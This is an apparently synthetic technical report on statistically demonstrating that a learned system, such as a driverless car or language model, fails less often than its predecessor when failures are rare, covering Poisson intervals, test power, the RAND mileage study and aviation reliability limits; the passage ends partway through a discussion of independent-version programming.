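# Measuring Improvement in the Failure Rates of Learned Systems When Failures Are Very Rare

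## Failure rates, exposure and the evidence in small counts

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include language models and the software that controls driverless cars. Developers replace these systems often, and usually claim that the new version fails less than the old one. Anyone can check such a claim by counting failures when they are common, but this is difficult when failures are very rare, because both versions produce so few. Suppose that one version of a driving system had 5 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and that its successor has driven 100 million miles without any. The developer must then work out how much safer, if at all, it can say the successor is.

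It is still hard to avoid counting failures. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that a single failing case proves only that failure is possible, not how often it will happen in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a further difficulty with learned systems. A tester can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a place in the code and repair it, but nobody knows which of a neural network's many parameters led to a particular mistake, and some mistakes will always remain. So the useful question about such a system is how often it fails, and the answer has to be statistical.

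### What goes into a failure rate

Here, a failure is an event of a stated kind and severity that the system should not produce, such as an injury crash or a harmful answer. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, measured in miles for a car and in conversations or tasks for a language model. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. Health statisticians use the same quantity. *Evaluation of the National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards* (Talih, Irimata and colleagues, 2023) defines a rate as the number of events divided by the population at risk. Many of the methods for rare failures are the same ones statisticians use for deaths and relapses.

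Small differences in how a failure rate is defined can change it a good deal. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, gives an example on its safety page. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that logs every crash of its own cars is counting crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

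The failure rate also depends on the operating conditions, meaning the places, users, tasks and circumstances in which people use the system. Wiesbrock imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both calculations are correct, but at the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany the accuracy would be 90.7%.

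A release is one version of the system's software or model, which may fail differently from the previous one. The base rate is the failure rate before the claimed improvement, and the improvement factor is the old rate divided by the new one. A benchmark rate is the failure rate of whatever people compare the system with, usually human drivers. Companies tend to report percentage reductions instead of factors, which can mislead readers near 100%, where similar percentages correspond to very different factors. A 90% reduction is a factor of ten, 95% is a factor of twenty, and 99% is a factor of a hundred.

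### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Multiply a failure rate by an exposure and the result is the expected number of failures, here called m. The number that actually occurs will vary around m by chance. The standard description of that variation is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k failures as

P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). Take a system with 3 expected failures over some distance. The formula gives it a 22% chance of exactly 3 failures. It also gives a 5% chance of none at all and an 8% chance of 6 or more, with nothing about the system having changed.

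*Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* (Akaishi, Ishii and colleagues, 2022) lists the formula's assumptions for relapses of neurological disease. The rate should not differ between patients, change over time, or depend on whether a relapse has already happened. For a driving system, this means that every mile carries the same small risk and that one crash does not make another more likely. Real systems meet these assumptions only roughly, since a new release or a new city can shift the rate and a language model's failures can come in clusters. Under the Poisson model the variance of the counts equals their mean, so Akaishi and colleagues suggest using a different distribution when the variance is much larger than the mean.

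When there are no failures, k = 0 and the formula reduces to e^(−m), the probability of seeing no failures when m were expected. This probability is 5% when m = 2.996, or about 3, and lower for any larger m. So if a system has run for an exposure of n without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a confidence bound, meaning the highest rate (or, for a lower bound, the lowest) that the observed count does not rule out at the stated level of confidence.

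Under this rule, 300 tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred. Ray and Thakkar apply the same bound to software that must fail no more than once in a billion runs, and find that demonstrating this by sampling alone would take about 3 billion runs without a failure.

### Intervals for small counts

Once failures have occurred, the same reasoning gives a range for m. The lower end is the value at which a count at least as high as the one observed would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the value at which a count at least as low would have that probability. Akaishi and colleagues work this out for 10 events. The limits for smaller counts follow from *Lower and upper 95 percent confidence limit factors*, a table for death rates from the CDC, the US public health agency. The rows for 0 and 100 come from the method that Talih and colleagues describe.

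| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | not defined |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |

Dividing the limits by the exposure turns them into rates. The upper limit for no failures is 3.69 rather than 3 because a two-sided interval has only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, while the rule of three uses the full 5%. Both figures are common, so readers may need to check which one an analyst has used.

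The last column of the table involves no miles or hours because relative precision depends on the number of failures. More exposure improves it only by bringing more failures. In its guidance on mortality data, the CDC approximates the standard error of a count, a measure of its typical chance variation, as the square root of the count. That is about 32% of the count for 10 failures and 10% for 100. Halving the relative uncertainty requires four times as many failures.

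Waymo's record shows that the same exposure can measure one failure rate much more precisely than another. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The reductions Waymo publishes imply about 183 crashes with any reported injury and about 3 with a serious injury or a death. From the count of 183, the expected number of crashes can be estimated to within about 15% either way, but for the count of 3, the top of the range is fourteen times the bottom.

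The safer a system becomes, therefore, the more exposure it takes to measure its failure rate equally well. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this sort of reasoning in *Driving to Safety* to conclude that autonomous vehicles would need millions, if not billions, of miles to demonstrate their reliability. Health statisticians handle the problem partly by declining to publish rates based on too few events. Talih and colleagues explain that the National Center for Health Statistics treats a rate as reliable only if it is based on at least 10 events, and that the older minimum for births and deaths was 20. The 5 crashes in the opening example would not meet either standard.

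### Significance and power

Before looking at the data, a tester chooses a significance level, usually 5%, which is how often they are willing to report a difference when there is none. A result is significant at the 5% level if a result at least as extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time when there is no real difference.

Waymo explains the idea with exam results. In a school district 30% of pupils fail a test, so a class of 20 should have about 6 failures. A class with 10 failures looks much worse than the district, but the interval for a count of 10, 4.80 to 18.39, includes 6, so the difference is not significant. The interval for a class with 1 failure ends at 5.57, just below 6, so that difference is significant.

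The company also describes a significant result as one where "we are 95% confident the result is not due to chance". This common description goes a little too far. The 5% is the probability of a significant result if there is no difference, which differs from the probability that there is no difference given the result. Similarly, the method behind a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true value at least 95% of the time, provided its assumptions hold.

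Ray and Thakkar stress that a standard interval is valid for a sample size chosen before anyone sees the data. This assumption is easy to break without noticing. If a tester keeps checking the results and stops when the interval looks satisfactory, a 95% interval will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The same problem arises when a developer chooses to announce a clean record at a particular moment because no failure has occurred yet. Bounds that stay valid at every stopping point avoid this problem, but they are somewhat wider.

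The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an improvement of a given size if the improvement is real. Suppose human drivers would average 4 serious crashes over some distance, a figure known well enough to treat as exact, and a driving system truly has half their rate, so that its expected number is 2. Human drivers would have no crashes over that distance 1.8% of the time, and at most one 9% of the time. In a test for a lower rate at the 5% level, only zero crashes would therefore count as significant. The system would have zero crashes just 14% of the time, so the test would miss a real halving of the crash rate in about six trials out of seven. Even a system with a tenth of the human crash rate would fail to show a significant improvement in a third of trials. Over ten times the distance, the power to detect the halving rises to about 98%.

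A non-significant result from a weak test therefore provides very little information, and it doesn't show that the old and new systems are equally safe. Waymo mostly pools the miles of all its releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power, and it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a significant result. Pooling is reasonable for comparing the service's overall record with that of human drivers, but it can't show whether one release improved on another.

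A 5% significance level can limit different errors, depending on what the analyst assumes at the start, so it helps to check that assumption. Analysts usually assume that nothing has improved, and the significance level then limits the risk of announcing an improvement that is not real. In one of his methods for setting the number of tests, Wiesbrock instead assumes that the system is good, with a true failure rate about half the permitted level. His significance level therefore limits the risk of rejecting a good system. Most outsiders would worry more about the risk of accepting a bad one, which is the other error rate.

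### Three claims about a safer system

A claim that a system has become safer may be a threshold claim (its failure rate is below some fixed figure), a comparison claim (its rate is lower than before) or a factor claim (its rate has fallen by at least some factor, such as ten). These are easy to confuse, and evidence that establishes one can be far from sufficient for another.

If an old release has 50 failures in 100 million miles and a new one has 10 over the same distance, a claim that the new release's failure rate is below a threshold depends only on the new release's data. The confidence interval for its rate ends at 18.4 failures per 100 million miles, so the developer can claim a rate below 20 but not one below 15, even though the observed rate is 10. Meeting a threshold does not show improvement, since the old release may have met it too.

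The other two claims need an interval for the improvement factor. Akaishi and colleagues give one for comparing two groups of patients. The true ratio of two rates, divided by the observed ratio, roughly follows the F distribution, a standard curve whose shape here depends only on the two counts. For 50 and 10 failures, the observed factor is 5 and the interval runs from roughly 2.7 to 11. The whole interval is above 1, so the comparison claim holds, and above 2, so a claim that failures have become at least twice as rare also holds. But the developer cannot claim a factor of at least 5, despite observing 5, and a factor of ten is neither established nor ruled out.

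The more failures the old system has recorded, the less uncertainty its count adds to the comparison. In one calculation, Waymo held its own record fixed at 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles and varied the number of human miles. Beyond about 100 million human miles, or some 165 crashes at the human rate, adding more made almost no difference to the interval. There are so many human drivers, and they crash so often, that using them as the benchmark adds hardly any statistical uncertainty. Using an earlier release that rarely failed would add more.

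The threshold claim in the opening example is straightforward, because the rule of three puts the successor's crash rate below about 3 per 100 million miles. The comparison and factor claims are harder because they also depend on the predecessor's rate, and its 5 crashes are compatible with any true rate from 1.6 to 11.7 per 100 million miles. The F approximation needs reasonably large counts for both releases, and an improvement factor cannot be calculated by dividing 5 by 0.

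## How much exposure it takes to show a large improvement

The calculation is simplest when the tester already knows the old failure rate and only has to count the new system's failures. This is nearly the case in comparisons with human drivers. Suppose that the new system is ten times safer. Its exposure can be measured in expected old failures, the number of failures that the old rate predicts over the same distance. If the old rate was 5 failures per million miles, a million miles is an exposure of 5 expected old failures. In this unit, the answers are the same for every old failure rate.

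### Detecting any improvement

A tester might claim an improvement only if the new system has no failures. By the rule of three, the test then needs enough exposure that the old system would be expected to fail 3 times, at the 5% significance level. A system that is ten times safer would be expected to fail 0.3 times over the same exposure, so it would have no failures with probability e^(−0.3), or 74%. About one trial in four would therefore miss a real tenfold improvement.

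Allowing one failure makes the test longer, but the safer system is more likely to pass. When m failures are expected, the Poisson probability of at most one is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is 4.74. Over that exposure, the safer system has 0.47 expected failures and a 92% chance of at most one.

The tester has to choose between these rules in advance. Suppose they plan to test for long enough that the old system would be expected to fail 3 times, but they see one failure and extend the test to 4.74 expected failures, hoping to see no more. A system that had not improved would pass this test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

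Even a system that never fails needs enough exposure that the old system would be expected to fail 3 times before its clean record becomes significant. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves that N hours of testing will often fail to distinguish a system that has one accident every N hours on average from one that never has accidents. Under the Poisson model, the system that has accidents will have a clean record over N hours 37% of the time. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) puts the exposure needed for a valid estimate at 3 to 10 times the average exposure per incident or more, which is consistent with the figures above.

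The same floor appears if the tester asks how strongly a clean record favours one rate over another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) does this for tests in which people try to get harmful answers out of a language model. It divides the probability of a clean record at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate. A ratio of 1 means that the record is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the lower rate. If the higher rate is p and the lower rate is r × p, the ratio after n prompts without harm is approximately

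e^(−n × p × (1 − r))

Suppose the old system fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, and we want to know whether the new system fails at the same rate or at half that rate. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, which is very little evidence of improvement. Reducing that ratio to 0.05 would take about 6,000 prompts without a failure. If the lower rate is a tenth of the higher one, about 3,300 are enough. The old system would be expected to fail 3.3 times on that many prompts.

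Tests with too little exposure can hide a tenfold difference in failure rates. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a language-model experiment in which tools failed at random at preset rates, with at most 50 trials in each combination of conditions. No failures occurred in any of the 30 combinations at a rate of 1 in 1,000, or in any of the 30 at 1 in 10,000. This is expected because 50 trials at the higher rate produce only 0.05 failures on average. The paper calls this lack of observed failures the empty-tail artifact and recommends checking the failure counts at the rarest rates before interpreting the overall curve.

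### Proving the size of the improvement

A developer who has made failures ten times rarer will probably want to claim more than some improvement. To claim at least a fivefold reduction, the tester must rule out every smaller reduction, including one just below fivefold. The test must therefore distinguish a tenth of the old rate from a fifth of it, and these differ only by a factor of two.

In a test long enough for the old system to have 97 expected failures, a system only five times safer would have 19.4 expected failures, and would have 12 or fewer just 5% of the time. A system ten times safer would have 9.7 expected failures, and would have 12 or fewer 82% of the time. Allowing up to 12 failures is therefore a workable test, and no shorter test of this kind has 80% power.

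The table applies the same calculation to other claims. In every row the true improvement is tenfold and the significance level is 5%.

| Claim | Expected old failures needed | New failures allowed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 3.0 | 0 | 74% |
| Any improvement | 4.7 | 1 | 92% |
| At least twofold | 12.6 | 2 | 87% |
| At least threefold | 27.5 | 4 | 86% |
| At least fivefold | 97 | 12 | 82% |
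| At least eightfold | about 1,100 | about 120 | 80% |

The table has no row for a claim of at least tenfold improvement. If the true factor is exactly ten, a valid test at the 5% level will support that claim only 5% of the time, however much exposure it uses. To show at least a tenfold improvement, a developer needs a system whose true improvement is greater than tenfold by some margin.

If the new system has no failures, a shorter test is enough to claim a fivefold fall in the failure rate: one over which the old system would be expected to fail 15 times. But this takes luck, because even a system that is ten times safer would be expected to fail 1.5 times in that test, and has only a 22% chance of having no failures.

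Showing how large an improvement is takes a lot of exposure. A tester needs roughly ten failures from the new system to distinguish a tenfold fall in the failure rate from a fivefold one. If the new system fails at a tenth of the old rate, that takes enough exposure to expect about a hundred failures from the old system.

Dividing the expected old failures by the base rate gives the exposure in miles, hours or tasks:

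| Base rate | Any improvement (no failures allowed) | Any improvement (one allowed) | At least fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 970,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 97 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million | 9.7 billion |

For a language model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations, supporting even the fivefold claim takes fewer than a million test conversations. The rate in the last row is close to the American road death rate per mile driven. At that rate, supporting the fivefold claim takes nearly 10 billion miles.

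### When the old rate is also an estimate

A developer comparing two releases rarely knows the old failure rate exactly. Przyborowski and Wilenski proposed the usual test for this case in 1940, and Krishnamoorthy and Thomson describe it in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (2004). The test takes the total number of failures as given and is based on how they divide between the two systems.

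Let a be the expected number of failures for the old system over its exposure, and b the expected number for the new one. The probability of seeing exactly x old failures and y new ones is the product of two Poisson probabilities. The total, x + y, is itself Poisson with mean a + b. Dividing the first probability by the probability of that total leaves

[(x + y)! / (x! × y!)] × [a / (a + b)]^x × [b / (a + b)]^y

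This is the binomial distribution, which also describes coin tosses. Each failure comes from the old system with probability a / (a + b), independently of the others. The unknown failure rates affect this probability only through their ratio. With equal exposures, the probability is 1/2 if nothing has improved and f / (f + 1) if the old system fails f times as often as the new one.

In the example that opened the previous section, the old release had 5 injury crashes and the new one had none over the same distance. If the releases were equally safe, the probability that all 5 crashes would involve the old one would be (1/2)^5, which is 1/32, or 3.1%. The developer can therefore claim an improvement at the one-sided 5% level. With 4 crashes against 0, the probability would be 1/16, or 6.3%, which is not significant. A two-sided test, which also allows for the new release being worse, doubles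 the probability for 5 against 0 to 1/16, so that result is not significant either.

The smallest improvement factor f that the crashes do not rule out is the solution to (f / (f + 1))^5 = 0.05. This is 1.22, far below ten, so the developer can claim a reduction of at least 18%. With equal exposure and no new failures, the old system must have had at least 8 failures to support a claim of a twofold improvement, 17 for fivefold and 32 for tenfold.

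The two exposures don't have to be equal. *exactci*, the guide to a statistical software package (Fay, 2026), compares 2 events in 17,877 units of exposure with 10 events in 20,000. If the rates were equal, we would expect 47% of the 12 events, or about 5.7, to fall in the first group. The two-sided probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed would be 4.2%, so this roughly 4.5-fold difference in rates is only just significant.

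More exposure for the old system also helps, up to a point. If the old system has ten times as much exposure as the new one, and the new one has no failures, 32 old failures are enough to show an improvement. The old system then averages 3.2 failures over an amount of exposure equal to the new system's, close to the 3 that would be enough if the old rate were known exactly.

When planning a comparison, the tester also has to allow for chance in both failure counts. With equal exposures and a true tenfold fall, the test reaches 80% power at a little over 9 expected old failures, about twice the exposure needed when the old rate is known. Showing that the fall is at least fivefold takes roughly 120 expected old failures, compared with 97 when the old rate is known. Estimating the old rate adds proportionally less here because most of the uncertainty already comes from the new system's dozen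 or so failures.

Smaller improvements take much more exposure to detect. In Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's tables of sample sizes for 80% power, detecting a 1.6-fold improvement requires enough exposure for 76 failures to be expected from the old system, compared with 21 for a 3-fold improvement and 14 for a 7-fold improvement. The last figure is a little high because the tables use only whole units of exposure.

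The conditional test is conservative when counts are small. The probabilities it can give are far apart, such as 6.3% for 4 failures against 0 and 3.1% for 5 against 0, so its real error rate is usually below the stated 5%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose the E-test, which doesn't treat the total number of failures as given. It estimates the failure rate the two systems would share if they were equal, then adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts that differ by at least as much as the observed pair, relative to their estimated variation. For 3 weed seeds in one sample of clover and none in another, the conditional test gives a two-sided probability of 25% and the E-test gives 8.8%. In an example about aircraft parts, where the new part fails half as often, the E-test needs 2,829 flying hours in total for 90% power and the conditional test needs 3,039.

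The E-test's error rate occasionally exceeds the stated level slightly. The E-test is also designed to test differences between rates, whereas the conditional test can test a claim that the rates differ by any chosen factor. The conditional test seems the better choice for a safety claim that must persuade a sceptical outsider, and its disadvantage is modest.

Peña (2012), in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates*, uses the conditional test to plan experiments on tumours in mice, and his method also works for factor claims about learned systems. He first finds the total number of events at which the test would be powerful enough, then the sample size that makes this total likely. For 80% overall power, each step can have a probability of about 89%, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. The resulting samples are somewhat larger than necessary, but they guarantee the power. He also simulated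 a test based on the normal distribution, which needs smaller samples, but at low event rates that test's real error rate could be higher than the stated 5% or far below it.

### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is Kalra and Paddock's study for RAND, an American research organisation. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) reports an earlier one by Smith, who calculated that a driverless car would need to drive 725,000 miles without a crash, or 300 million without a fatal one, to show with 99% confidence that it crashed less often than human drivers. Google's cars had covered about 435,000 miles by April 2013.

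Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles as their human benchmark. They then answered three questions, each with its own formula.

The first was how far cars must drive without a failure to show that their rate is no higher than the benchmark. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure and C is the confidence level, the distance is

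n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

This is a more exact form of the rule of three. For deaths at 95% confidence, it gives 275 million miles, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover.

Real cars will have failures, so the second question was how far they must drive to measure their rate to a chosen precision. For a true rate λ and a relative error of δ, the formula is

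n = (z / δ)² / λ

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring to within 20% requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, failures. If the cars killed people at the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

The third question was how far the cars must drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. If the human rate is H and the cars' true rate is λ, the distance is

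n = λ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ)]²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0 for 50% power and 0.842 for 80%. For cars with a death rate 20% below the human one, the formula gives 5 billion miles at 50% power and 11 billion at 80%. Showing an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
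|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before the public used them, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommended developing other test methods and running pilot programmes, with regulations designed to change as evidence came in. They also mentioned an easier standard, under which developers would only have to show that their cars were not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. Meeting this standard could take fewer miles if the cars were in fact better.

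Kalra and Paddock treated the human rates as known, and acknowledged that this made their answers optimistic. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, many crashes and injuries go unreported, and human driving changes over time. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and they thought better vehicle design might lower it further, but it stopped falling. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a rate between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with a rise from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic. At 1.37, the failure-free distance drops substantially, from 275 million miles to about 219 million, but the conclusion doesn't change.

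### Where the RAND formula breaks down

The study's examples use a 20% improvement, while this report is about improvements of 90%. For a death rate 90% below the human one, the third formula gives about 70 million miles at 80% power. Over that distance human drivers would cause 0.76 deaths on average, and 47% of the time they would cause none. The test's true power is therefore zero, because the result would not be significant even if the cars drove all 70 million miles without killing anyone.

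The exact Poisson test needs 435 million miles, with one death allowed.

| True improvement in the death rate | RAND formula, 80% power | Exact test, at least 80% power | Human deaths expected over the RAND distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.3 billion miles | about 13 billion | 124 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 0.8 |

Using a normal distribution in place of the Poisson, with the square root of the count as its standard error, gives the wrong interval when there are no failures. The standard error is then 0 and the interval has zero width, as if a clean record of any length proved that the rate was zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions a similar warning from emergency medicine, where Jovanovic and Zalenski advised doctors in 1997 to use exact intervals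 or the rule of three for events that are rare or have not yet happened.

Kalra and Paddock say that the normal approximation needs more than 30 expected failures. At 80% power, their formula meets this condition only for improvements smaller than about 31%, yet their charts extend to much larger ones. The correct distances are longer, so the mistake doesn't help their argument. But anyone who used the formula to plan a test of a large improvement would plan a distance several times too short.

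### Objections to the RAND study

Blum (2016), in *Logic of self-driving car policy escapes RAND corporation*, called the result mathematically obvious and said that it missed the point for public policy. The figure of 275 million miles does follow almost immediately from the death rate. The distances needed to prove a precise rate or a small improvement are less obvious and far longer. Proving a 20% improvement takes about 40 times as many miles, and proving a 5% improvement takes nearly 800 times as many.

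The website Driverless Future made a more detailed case, arguing in part that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This is correct, because the Poisson model assumes independent events and deaths in the same car are not independent. But the correction lowers the human rate to 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which raises the required failure-free distance from 275 million miles to 291 million.

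Another objection on the website was that the failure rate of a driverless car isn't constant. After a crash, the developer can correct the fault in every car at once, so the rate should fall as the fleet drives. This distinguishes driverless cars from most products, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed for a claim about the latest release, because miles driven before a correction are weaker evidence if the correction changes the system.

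A third argument was that keeping a safer car off the road leads to avoidable deaths, because human drivers kill people too. Kalra and Paddock recognised this risk when they discussed the power of their tests. The argument may justify allowing cars onto the road with weaker evidence, but that is a decision about acceptable risk and does not make the evidence any stronger.

The strongest objection is that testers should count milder crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, which he posted to a system safety mailing list in reply to the study, Bishop (2016) noted that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. A hundred cars could drive this in a year. He added that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal. Driverless Future similarly argued that a car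 much better at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones.

The reduction in required exposure is very large. The table below uses the website's crash rates for 2015 and the exact test with at least 80% power, again for a true tenfold fall. The comparisons depend somewhat on whether the rates count crashes or crashed vehicles, but this would not change the overall pattern.

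| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles to show any improvement | Miles to show at least fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 201 | 2.4 million | 48 million |
| Injury crash | 56 | 8.5 million | 174 million |
| Fatal crash | 1.03 | 461 million | 9.4 billion |

Ten million miles would usually be enough to show a tenfold fall in injury crashes. Human drivers would have 5.6 such crashes over that distance, so one or none would be a significant reduction. A system with a tenth of the human crash rate would achieve this 89% of the time. When the study came out, Paddock said in a statement carried by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. That is true of deaths and small improvements, but too pessimistic for a fall this large in injury crashes. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance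 Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of low-severity collisions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that by 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had significant reductions of around 90% in insurance claims.

Large improvements in common events are therefore easy to detect, and the objectors were right that RAND's headline figures obscured this. But a large fall in crashes implies a similar fall in fatal crashes only if the proportion of crashes that kill someone stays the same. Among human drivers it is about 1 in 200. A driverless car with 20 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, one of them fatal, would have 90% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers but almost as many fatal ones. After 48 million miles, enough to show a fivefold fall in crashes,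 it would have about a 62% chance of having had no fatal crashes.

Seat belts and airbags make such a car less likely, but the chance of a death also depends on the speed of the crash and on who gets hit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* warns that the relation between near-accidents and accidents probably breaks down in difficult, rare cases. Those may be the cases in which a learned system kills people. A much lower crash rate is good evidence that the death rate is lower, but weaker evidence that it has fallen by the same factor. Showing even a fivefold fall using fatal crashes alone would take the 9.4 billion miles in the table.

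## Whether testing before use can establish a very low failure rate

If developers had to drive a car billions of miles before it carried passengers, they would never put it into service. Engineers had already faced this problem with aircraft software, and two papers from 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing can show that a system meets the most demanding failure-rate requirements.

### The aviation target

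Under certification guidance for large passenger aircraft, any failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours (10^−9 per hour). Regulators derived this figure from a rough budget. At the time, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators therefore allowed one accident caused by system faults per 10 million hours and divided that allowance equally among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures.

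Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to a standard like this. Their example allows one failure per billion ten-hour flights, or 10^−10 per hour, which is ten times stricter than the usual target. The middle column below gives their results, and the last column applies the rule of three to the usual target.

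| Copies running day and night | Expected wait for one failure at 10^−10 per hour | Failure-free time needed to show 10^−9 per hour (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 34,200 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. They also considered extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and repair bugs, but in the six programs they examined, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

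One exception is a system that receives an input only once a month, which can fail on a much larger share of its inputs and still meet the same hourly target. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure during testing falls to 16 days, compared with 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day. This could help with equipment that acts only in emergencies, but not with flight-control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second. Somebody also has to check whether each answer was right.

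The sceptical argument is about the rarest and most severe failures, and it has much less force against claims about common ones. Driverless cars are close to the boundary. Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, and moderately reliable if it fails between once in 10 million hours and once in 1,000 hours. At 25 miles per hour, the speed RAND assumed for its test fleet, human drivers cause about one death per 3.7 million hours, which counts as moderate. A car ten times safer would cause about one per 37 million hours, which is ultrareliable. Injury crashes are well inside the moderate range, and a language model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations is even easier to test.

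### Predicting from a clean record

The other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), approached the problem through prediction, by considering how likely a system that has run for t hours without a failure is to run for another t hours without one.

The answer depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose they knew very little and treated every failure rate as equally likely. At a failure rate of λ, the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so after the test each rate keeps a weight proportional to that number. The probability of surviving a further s hours at the same rate is e^(−λs). Averaging this over all the rates, using the weights, gives

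probability of surviving s more hours = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of completing another 1,000. Its chance of completing another 10,000 is only 1 in 11. To have a 99% chance of surviving a given period, a system must already have run for 99 times as long without failing. For its chance of failing in the next hour to be one in a billion, it must have run without failing for about a billion hours.

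Statisticians often represent "knowing very little" with the Jeffreys prior instead, which gives more weight to low failure rates. With this prior, a system that has run t hours without failure has a 71% chance of surviving another t hours, rather than 50%. The failure-free period needed for the one-in-a-billion target is then half as long, but 500 million hours is still too long to test in practice.

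Stronger initial confidence raises an assessor's confidence after the test. If their initial belief is equivalent to b hours of failure-free running, the chance of surviving another s hours after t hours of testing without failure becomes (b + t) / (b + t + s). For a 1,000-hour test to give an even chance of surviving the next million hours, b must be 999,000. Almost all the confidence must therefore exist before the test begins, and the sceptics doubted that anyone could justify it.

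### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Engineers make hardware very reliable by installing several copies of a part and letting them vote. Software engineers hoped to do the same with several programs written by separate teams, a method called N-version programming. If three programs each fail on a fraction p of inputs, independently of one another, then at least two fail together on a fraction

3p² − 2p³, or about 3p²

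Butler and Finelli give an example in which p is one in a million. Three million clean runs, which take five weeks at one run per second, would support that figure for one program. The formula then puts joint failures at 3 in a trillion runs, or about 1 in 100 million per hour, so five weeks of testing would seem to have established ultrareliability.

A very low estimate of the failure rate depends on the failures being independent. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli put the probability of failure in an hour anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100.

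Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption in 1986. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program, which reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all used the same specification and worked separately. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the acceptance test would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

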